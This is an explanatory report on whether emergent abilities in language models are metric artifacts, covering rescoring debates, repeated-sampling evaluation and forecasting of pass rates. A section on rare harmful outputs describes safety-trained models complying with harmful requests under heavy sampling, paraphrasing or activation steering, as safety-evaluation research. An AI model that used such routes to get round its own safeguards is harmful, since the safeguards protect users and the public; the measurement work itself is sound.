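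Berti and colleagues also have doubts about edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. The answers 2724 and 9725 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. If each digit is a token, edit distance scores both mistakes the same. This is a good reason not to report edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill. It is a weaker objection to the rescoring premise, which only requires edit distance to reflect how often the model gets individual tokens right.

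In a second test, Schaeffer and colleagues kept exact match but generated more questions to measure lower accuracies. All four models scored above chance, and on a logarithmic vertical axis their accuracy rose as expected from the mathematical model.

Berti and colleagues object that the logarithmic axis hides a jump. They are right that accuracy on the longer answers still jumps from below 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest models. But Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted a steep climb, and they were testing whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. Forecasters can extrapolate from a tiny but measurable score, but not from a score of exactly zero. The test counts against the claim that small models lack the ability altogether. The rise in accuracy is still just as steep, though, so Schaeffer and colleagues go too far in saying that emergent abilities "evaporate" with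 better statistics.

### Which BIG-Bench metrics show jumps

If emergence belonged to a task and a model family, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, it should show up under every reasonable metric. To check, they surveyed the published BIG-Bench results with a formula from the BIG-Bench project itself. For scores $y_1,\dots,y_n$, ordered by model size, the emergence score is

$$E=\frac{\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\arg\max_i y_i-\arg\min_i y_i\big)\,\big(\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i\big)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}.$$

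The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. The denominator is the size of a typical change in score from one model to the next. The ratio is high when one change accounts for most of the difference and the other changes are small.

Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence by this formula. Because a high score only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used labels that Jason Wei had assigned by hand. The cases he labeled emergent involved four of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of those cases.

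Berti and colleagues think the formula misses real jumps. Their example is a family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, the median step is 10, and the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5. They say that Schaeffer and colleagues require a score above 100 and suggest that anything from 20 up might reasonably count. (The paper's text states no such cutoff, and the example would fail the lower one as well.)

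A more basic problem is that the formula depends heavily on the number of models and on how flat the rest of the curve is. Ten models that improve in even steps get a score of 9, higher than the 8.5 for the jump from 20% to 90%. Changing the four scores to 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90% raises the result to about 850. A count of metrics based on this formula is therefore weak support for the rescoring premise.

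The hand labels don't use the formula, but the 92% is only informative if exact match and multiple-choice accuracy make up much less than 92% of all the curves that the labels cover, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't report that share. They do note that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so jumps had some chance to appear under other metrics.

The distortion premise also doesn't easily explain some of the survey's results. In Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint, emergence appears most often under multiple-choice accuracy. Errors compounding over a long answer can't explain these cases, because the model only has to rank the options. The benchmark's average would jump only if many questions flipped from wrong to right at about the same model size, and smooth probabilities don't guarantee that. Compounding should matter most in arithmetic, but when two members of Wei's team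 sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, they were surprised to find that a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent.

Some jumps may be noise. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, so a researcher who looks through every combination will probably find a few impressive jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million. Their own figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough to support the argument.

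### LaMDA and the Brier score

For a more direct test of rescoring, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. (Berti and colleagues note that one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had no jump under the original metric either.)

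*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the task. Suppose a test has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always assigns each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The score has halved, although neither model's output depends on the question. The paper therefore counts only scores below 0.75 as progress on such a test.

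The paper then applies this standard to LaMDA. The published Brier scores look too low for the usual formula, so the paper assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided them by the number of options. Random guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than random guessing. If the assumption is right, the smooth part of the curve shows models becoming less confidently wrong, and the ability to pick the right answer still appears only at the largest size.

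This matches what Wei and colleagues found in the same model family, where larger models gave less extreme probabilities and scores for the right and wrong options improved together. Becoming less overconfident is a real improvement that the Brier score should reward, but it is different from learning to answer the question. The new metric removed the jump at least partly because it measures something else, so this test of the rescoring premise is much less convincing than the one on GPT-3.

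### Creating jumps in vision models

In the last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt jumps in ability instead of removing them. They used vision models, where they knew of no such jumps, and changed only the metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) describes an experiment with small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The paper then defines a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score was flat at first and then rose sharply.

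They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images improved gradually with size, but it jumped when a network got credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly. As with the digits of a long sum, the probability of getting the whole set right is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each image right.

In a 2024 interview about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, co-author Brando Miranda compared the vision experiments to an intervention, in which the experimenter changes one variable and watches the effect. These experiments are the best evidence for the distortion premise, since nobody disputes that the underlying improvement was smooth. But they show only that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump. Whether the jumps in language models arose this way depends on whether the models' underlying improvement was also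 smooth, which the vision experiments did not test.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between drafts. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS, they called it possibly responsible for some of them. They also allowed that other abilities may appear abruptly because the power law itself has a break, and explicitly stated that language models may have emergent abilities.

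### Exact match as the thing users want

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary, and the user can't do much with 37. Wei adds that researchers work to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so it should measure the behavior people care about.

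Miranda answers that schools routinely give partial credit. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes that the student can't do arithmetic. That is a fair point about what it means to have an ability, but partial credit doesn't help someone who needs the correct total. Schaeffer and colleagues conceded that the best metric depends on human preferences and knew of no study of whether human judgments of quality have thresholds of their own.

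Wei disputes the importance of the conclusion, but not the points about smoothness, distortion and rescoring. A jump caused by the metric can still be a jump in usefulness if the metric matches what users need.

The two sides also define emergence differently. Schaeffer and colleagues deny that the change is sharp. Wei grants that accuracy might well rise smoothly if someone trained models at every intermediate size, but would still call the ability emergent because the curve is flat up to some size and nobody could predict the later rise by extending the flat part. Wei thinks a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

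Wei and colleagues had rescored three generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and performance still jumped at the same model sizes. This seems to count against the claim that the metric causes the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change abruptly. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words an answer shares with a reference text, and takes the geometric mean of the four results. A perfect three-word answer gets zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

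This reply doesn't cover the loss, and Wei points to a large kink in the loss curve for IPA transliteration. The kink challenges the premise that token probabilities change smoothly with scale, because the loss is computed directly from those probabilities.

Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Exact match can't produce this shape from a steadily improving probability, because the expected score rises whenever the probability of the correct answer does. Multiple-choice accuracy can produce it if a tempting wrong option temporarily gains probability faster than the right one. Such a curve therefore rules out the simplest form of the argument, in which the score depends only on the correct answer's probability, but it doesn't show that the probability jumped.

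Similarly, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, makes small models worse and large models much better. Wei suspects that when a small model reasons at length, its own reasoning leads it to wrong answers.

Berti and colleagues, following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, argue that scaling curves cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. They would call an ability emergent if researchers found a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it and showed that changing the mechanism changes the behavior. By that standard, neither a smooth curve nor a sudden jump shows whether an ability is emergent. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei has catalogued have not been tested this way.

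### Choosing a metric in hindsight

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection in a discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. Once the results are in, someone can always find a metric that makes the curve look smooth. The mathematics is trivial. If accuracy rises with model size as $A(N)$, define a new score by applying the inverse function $A^{-1}$ to the accuracy. Then

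$$A^{-1}\big(A(N)\big)=N,$$

and the new score is a perfectly straight line. It is also useless for prediction, because nobody can construct it without already knowing the curve.

One commenter objected that Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance for one set of tasks and the Brier score for another after the jumps were public. Benchmark designers had chosen accuracy before they knew how models would scale, and the jumps appeared anyway. The commenter accepted that rescoring removes the jump but disputed the conclusions drawn from this, especially the claim that the improvement was predictable all along.

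Another commenter replied that neither metric is contrived, since wanting to give credit for nearly correct answers is natural and the Brier score dates from 1950. Unlike Miranda, the commenter thought that people don't normally grade human students this way, and suggested that researchers may therefore not have considered partial credit. The commenter attributed the grading habit to practical matters, such as the cost of evaluation and the lack of access to a student's probabilities. The commenter also made the testable prediction that progress on most benchmarks would continue without sudden jumps under these two metrics.

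The log-probability of the answer is easier to defend than either. Researchers were already using loss for scaling laws in 2020, and the BIG-Bench project had reported smooth log-probabilities before Schaeffer and colleagues wrote their paper. When the answer is sampled and only one wording is acceptable, the relation between log-probability and exact match also follows from their definitions, not from a fit to anyone's results.

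That answers the charge that the metric is arbitrary, but a natural metric can still be useless for prediction. Later in the same discussion, a critic asked what anyone had successfully predicted with edit distance and similar metrics in the two and a half years since the paper came out. Answering that would take a forecast made from small models before anyone had tested the large one, rather than another smooth curve drawn after the fact.

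## Measuring very small success rates by repeated sampling

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of answering each question on a 200-question benchmark correctly. If it tries every question once, it scores zero about 82% of the time, because $0.999^{200}\approx 0.82$. A model with a tenth of that success rate scores zero about 98% of the time. Both models usually score zero, so a scaling curve may look flat even when the success rate has risen tenfold.

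*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a test's resolution as the smallest difference in success probability it can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues had improved the resolution of GPT-3's arithmetic scores by adding questions. Hu and colleagues instead have the model attempt the same questions many more times. With 1,000 attempts per question, the first model above would produce about 200 correct answers, enough to estimate its average success rate with a standard error of about 7% of its value.

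The definition of a correct answer doesn't change. This makes repeated sampling less open to Wei's objection to partial credit, since 37 is still a wrong answer to 15 + 23. The score becomes continuous only because it now records how often the model gets 38. (Extra attempts give a better estimate for these 200 questions, but they don't show how the model would do on others.)

### What an estimate costs

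A model with success rate $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once, but one success is too few to estimate $p$ well. Reducing the standard error to 10% of $p$ takes about $100/p$ attempts.

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Attempts for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 900 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 million |

Small models use less compute per attempt, but this doesn't make up for their low success rates. In the earlier ten-token example, the smallest model needs about nine million attempts per success, and the next model, which is ten times larger, needs about 3,000. If each attempt with the larger model takes ten times as much compute, a success with the smaller one still takes about 300 times as much compute as a success with the larger one.

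Estimating pass@k has a complication of its own. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced both HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests, and the usual estimator. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts at a problem pass, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all fail. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. With one success in ten attempts, the estimator gives 0.50 for pass@5, while the substitution gives 0.41.

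Chen and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. It passed one of their example problems only 0.5% of the time, but 100 attempts at that rate have a 39% chance of including a success. For a smaller Codex model, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more useful when only one has to work.

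### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The critic on LessWrong wanted to see a prediction made in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one for pass rates. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its HumanEval results, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law to the average log pass rate:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big]=a\,C^{-b}.$$

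OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This forecast is evidence that a generated-text score can be predictable over a large gap in compute. But OpenAI couldn't estimate very low pass rates, so it could fit the law only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once. The forecast therefore leaves out the problems that the small models never solved, which are the ones where an ability would look most emergent.

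Like the average log-probability, the average log pass rate depends heavily on the hardest problems, so it can rank models differently from the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders could not check the forecast in detail.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu and colleagues tried to make such forecasts in the open. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until $r$ of them pass, and records the number of attempts $K$. The estimated pass rate is

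$$\text{PU}=\frac{r}{K}.$$

Easy questions need only a few attempts, which leaves more computation for the hard ones. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and limited sampling to 10,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 per question on the other tasks.

They prove that $r/K$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, but it is too high on average when $r$ is small. For a true rate of 0.001 and $r=1$, the average estimate is about 0.007, because a lucky success on the first attempt counts as a pass rate of 100%. With $r=2$ it is about 0.002. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ with $r$ of at least 2 would remove the bias. The bias may not have affected the HumanEval results much, since the example rates in the appendix are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed number of attempts.

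Those examples show what the extra resolution reveals:

| HumanEval problem | 0.03 billion parameters | 0.1 billion | 0.2 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.9 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy one | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35% | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| A hard one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

The success rate on the hard problem rises 13-fold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, although a single attempt would nearly always fail at every size. The three smallest models had no recorded successes on it, so the resolution of repeated sampling is limited in practice.

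To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law with no floor. The pass rate is then $\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, the same curve that Schaeffer and colleagues used for exact match. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln \text{PU})=\ln c-\alpha\ln N.$$

In the ten-token example, the three smallest models have success rates of 0.0000001, 0.0003 and 0.018, which become 2.77, 2.08 and 1.39 on this scale. The next point on the line is 0.69, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.135.

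Hu and colleagues fitted this law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They did this once with the average pass rate and once question by question. For questions with too few successes, the question-by-question version also used the loss on the reference answer.

| Task | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
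|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text series | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (2.9% too high) |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (1.7% too high) |
| Emoji Movie (guessing films from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

The paper's headline forecast had a relative error of only 0.05%. This was partly luck, because even 10,000 attempts at every problem would leave a sampling error of roughly 0.2% in the measured score. The extrapolation was also short. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.5 times the compute, while OpenAI had extrapolated across a factor of at least 1,000. Still, without repeated sampling there would have been little to fit on the last two tasks, where even the target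 model succeeds less than 0.4% of the time.

### Why token probabilities can't replace the samples

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why the pass rate generally can't be calculated from token probabilities without sampling. First, a task can have many valid solutions, as Majumdar also points out. Second, a single solution can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer can represent "123" as one token, as "12" and "3", or as three separate digits. The probability of writing "123" is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, but a standard log-probability score covers only one.

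The loss can still be useful once someone has measured pass rates on enough questions to learn how loss relates to pass rate. But Hu and colleagues found no one-to-one relationship on individual questions, and a loss of 1.0 doesn't by itself imply any particular accuracy.

PassUntil is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so sampling until it succeeds takes about four attempts even if it has no ability on the task. These correct guesses hide small improvements, so Hu and colleagues restrict the method to tasks on which random guessing scores essentially zero.

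Models can also pass open-ended tasks by luck. On Emoji Movie, an answer passes if the film's title appears anywhere in the text, and some titles are common words such as "It". Models of very different sizes passed these questions at similar rates, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the task's 50 questions. If the true success rate is one in 100,000, a grader that wrongly passes one answer in 10,000 would produce ten false successes for every real one.

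### Accelerated emergence

Eight BIG-Bench tasks test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, Hu and colleagues found that pass rates rose smoothly as models grew, but increasingly faster than the scaling law predicts, so the line bent downward. They call this accelerated emergence, and it limits how far forecasts from small models can be trusted. On the other three tasks, the shape of the curve was unclear because one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

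Tasks with several steps are an obvious suspect, but Hu and colleagues prove that they bend the line the other way. If each step follows the law at its own speed, then

$$-\ln\text{PU}=\sum_i c_iN^{-\alpha_i}.$$

The fast-improving steps help a lot at first, but later the slowest-improving step limits progress, so progress slows relative to a straight line. A floor under the loss has the same effect, since it is a term with $\alpha_i=0$. Compounding errors can explain why exact match rises steeply, but not why it would rise faster than the law predicts.

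Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task. One might work better in small models, while another might improve faster with model size. If the better mechanism determines the result, the curve follows the first mechanism's line and then switches to the second's steeper line. A two-mechanism curve fits their data better than the original law, but it has more adjustable parameters, and they call their test of the explanation superficial.

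A simpler possible explanation is that the questions differ in difficulty, which may make steady improvement look like acceleration once pass rates are averaged. Suppose $-\ln(\text{pass rate})$ halves with each increase in model size on every question, starting from 0.25 on half the questions and 2.5 on the other half. The average pass rate then goes from 43% to 58% to 74%, and $\ln(-\ln(\text{average pass rate}))$ falls by 0.45 and then by 0.57, although no question's improvement accelerates on this scale. Hu and colleagues fitted only the averages for these tasks because they expected the questions to be about equally hard. With 20 questions per task, this assumption is worth checking.

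### How success grows with the number of attempts

Differences in difficulty between problems also affect what happens when a model gets more attempts. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the average pass@k falls roughly as a power law in $k$. This is puzzling because on any single problem with success rate $p$, the chance of failing all $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially.

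In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace the power law to the problems with tiny success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every problem had a success rate of 0.5, the chance would be only 0.1% after ten attempts. They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero.

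Resolution is also worst near zero. With 1,000 attempts per problem, an evaluator can't distinguish a success rate of 0.0001 from 0.000001, but can count the problems with no successes. The same paper fits a distribution to the measured rates and takes this count into account. On synthetic data, this method recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary line fit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a distribution, and spreads the sampling budget unevenly across problems. Both methods assume a shape for the distribution near zero to make up for some of the missing measurements.

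Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) returned to forecasting across model sizes in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 GSM8K problems and 128 from the harder mathematics benchmark MATH. On GSM8K, forecasts for the largest model became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of its compute. The error in $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$ then settled at about 10% for $k=1$ and $k=100$. If the true pass@k is 5%, an error of that size means a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. Forecasts from the likelihood of reference solutions did about as well.

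### Rare successes by agents

For agents, a single attempt can take hours, so thousands of repetitions are rarely practical. Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed two shortcuts in 2024. The milestone method divides a task into stages, starts the agent at the beginning of each one, and multiplies the success rates. If each of four stages has a 10% success rate, which is easy to measure, the estimate for the whole task is 0.01%. In expert best-of-N, a person chooses among several suggested continuations at each step, and the more help the agent needed, the lower the estimate.

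*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both estimates with success rates from 100 full runs per task. The milestone estimates were accurate when a run counted only if the agent completed every milestone in order. When only the final answer mattered, the milestone estimates were too low because agents reached the answer by routes that skipped the milestones. On seven of ten tasks, the true rate then lay outside the confidence interval.

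Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true rates. Its formula multiplies the estimate by at most one half at every step, even when the expert accepts the agent's first suggestion. After ten steps, an agent that needed no help would get an estimate of 0.1% or less. Højmark and colleagues could test only success rates high enough to show up in 100 runs, so the errors for rarer successes remain unknown.

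Sometimes an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that ten failures at each of four milestones are still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of nearly 9% per milestone. The resulting bound for the whole task depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the probability of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, that 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. Both bounds also assume that there are no other routes to the goal, an assumption that failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

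### Rare harmful outputs

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will do so regularly when it handles billions of queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

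To reduce the number of samples needed, they sample from a version of the model that they have made less safe by altering its internal activations. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling. The method combines the two kinds of score, since a judge decides from the text whether an answer is harmful and token probabilities determine how much it counts. It requires access to the model's weights.

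Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample without using an altered model. They pause generation at intervals, copy the unfinished answers that seem more likely to produce the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. A version guided only by the score of the unfinished text needed more than twice as many.

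Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over the number of queries instead of model size. They measure the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small test set, take the ten highest, and apply the same double logarithm as PassUntil. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, they expect

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n))=a+b\ln n.$$

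The forecasts used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all misuse settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

Most of these experiments used the log-probability of one fixed harmful answer, because it takes a single pass to compute. This measure leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The extreme values often followed the expected line in this experiment too, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

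Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can distort such small numbers. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 5,000, 10,000 samples have an 86% chance of including at least one false alarm. A precise estimate may also apply only to one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to one request rose from 0.02% to 45%.

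## Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than the right answer's log-probability

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from one model to the next, mainly because it depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Repeated sampling does little to help, because the evaluator reads each option's probability directly, so there is no sampling error to remove.

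### From log-probability to accuracy

In their 2024 paper on forecasting benchmark scores, Schaeffer and colleagues break down how accuracy is calculated. An evaluator converts the options' log-probabilities into probabilities, normalizes these over the listed options, and computes the Brier score or accuracy. Converting a log-probability into a probability loses no information, but the original probabilities can't be recovered after normalizing. A correct option with a probability of 0.01 has a choice-normalized probability of 0.91 if the wrong options' probabilities add up to 0.001, and of 0.09 if they add up to 0.1.

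The two scores can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose a question has two options, and moving to a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of the wrong one from 0.002 to 0.03. The correct option's log-probability improves from −6.9 to −4.6, but its choice-normalized probability falls from 0.33 to 0.25 because the wrong option's probability grew by a larger factor.

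Even after normalizing over the choices, accuracy and the Brier score can depend on how the wrong options divide the remaining probability. On a question with four options, a choice-normalized probability above 0.5 for the correct option guarantees a correct choice, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong choice. Between those values, accuracy depends on the split. A correct option at 0.4 is chosen if the three wrong options are at 0.2 each, but not if one of them is at 0.5. The Brier score changes less drastically with the split. With the correct option at 0.4, it can be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.72.

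Writing the choice-normalized probability $q$ as log-odds shows why normalizing does so much damage:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln P(\text{correct option})-\ln\sum_{\text{wrong}}P(\text{option}).$$

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct option and its rival, which usually rise together. Suppose that as models grow, the correct option's log-probability goes from −9 to −3 and its rival's goes from −8.5 to −3.2. If each value also fluctuates by about 0.4 from model to model, that fluctuation is tiny compared with a rise of 6. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the trend but not the noise, so the difference rises by only 0.7, from −0.5 to 0.2, and fluctuates by almost 0.6 if the two fluctuations are independent.

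Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute increases. This is probably because models learn to predict what kind of answer a question calls for before they learn to identify the right one. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

### Correlation with compute, question by question

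Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely each score correlated with training compute within a family, so each benchmark gives a distribution of correlations instead of one number.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the correct option's log-probability. Converting the log-probabilities to probabilities didn't change the correlations, because they were rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores. Normalizing the probabilities reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little or no further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

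The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues summarized each distribution with four statistics, including its mean and median, and checked how often the scores came out in the expected order. The scores did so at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson correlation, at least 85.6% with Spearman's rank correlation, and at least 90.4% with Kendall's.

The Brier score did not restore the correlation with compute that normalization had removed, even though Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had earlier used it to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. A continuous score can remove a sudden jump on one question and still follow compute poorly, because the quantity it is calculated from changes irregularly.

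Part of the final drop, from the Brier score to accuracy, is an artifact of the method, because an all-or-nothing score can't closely match a steadily rising quantity. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, the rank correlation with model size is only 0.58, even though no model did worse than a smaller one. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because the choice-normalized probability is continuous.

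Each correlation also uses few data points, from 6 to 13 in most of the series. With six points, a score unrelated to compute would have a correlation above 0.75 by chance about 5% of the time, too rarely to explain the results. A more important limitation is that several of the "families" are one model saved at different stages of training. In those cases compute grew only because the model was trained on more text, so the results are weaker evidence about model size than the word "family" implies.

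The study measures correlation, not forecast error. A log-probability that stays almost flat and then jumps has a perfect rank correlation with compute as long as it never falls, but nobody could predict the jump from the flat part. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold out the larger models to test forecasts.

Scores that ignore the wrong options can still be hard to extrapolate on some benchmarks. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to a score based on the correct answer's likelihood. When they left one model size out of the fit, the average error in predicting that size's score was about 5% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and 24% on SciQ, a set of science questions.

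In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues gave models relevant documents to read before each question and measured which models benefited most. The result depended on whether the metric took the wrong options into account. The documents helped small and lightly trained models more when measured by the correct answer's likelihood, but helped large and heavily trained models more when measured by choice-normalized probability or accuracy. On five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, the Brier score matched the error rate on which models gained more, while the correct answer's likelihood matched it on only one.

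One plausible reason is that training on a document makes every option on its topic more likely, and a larger model is better at telling the options apart. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at the right answer's likelihood would have misjudged accuracy. Developers run the same risk when they choose training data using proxy metrics that ignore the wrong options.

### Why averaging doesn't settle it

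Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions doesn't cancel the irregularities on single questions, because accuracy is not a linear function of the options' probabilities. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to becoming more probable than the right one.

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the correct option's log-probability lead over its strongest rival is positive. If this lead is normally distributed across a benchmark with an average of 1, accuracy is 100% with no spread, 84% with a standard deviation of 1, and 69% with a standard deviation of 2. If the average is −1, the same spreads give 0%, 16% and 31%. Variation between questions cancels out in the average lead, but it changes how many questions have a positive lead and therefore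 changes accuracy.

This shows that the average log-probability doesn't determine accuracy, but average accuracy may still be predictable. If the whole distribution of leads shifts smoothly with compute, accuracy will also change smoothly. Earlier studies that Schaeffer and colleagues cite found scores averaged over many benchmarks easier to forecast than scores on single tasks.

Averages can mislead in another way, by hiding groups of questions that move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks known for sudden jumps, including MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. Their score for a question is

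$$-(1-q)^2,$$

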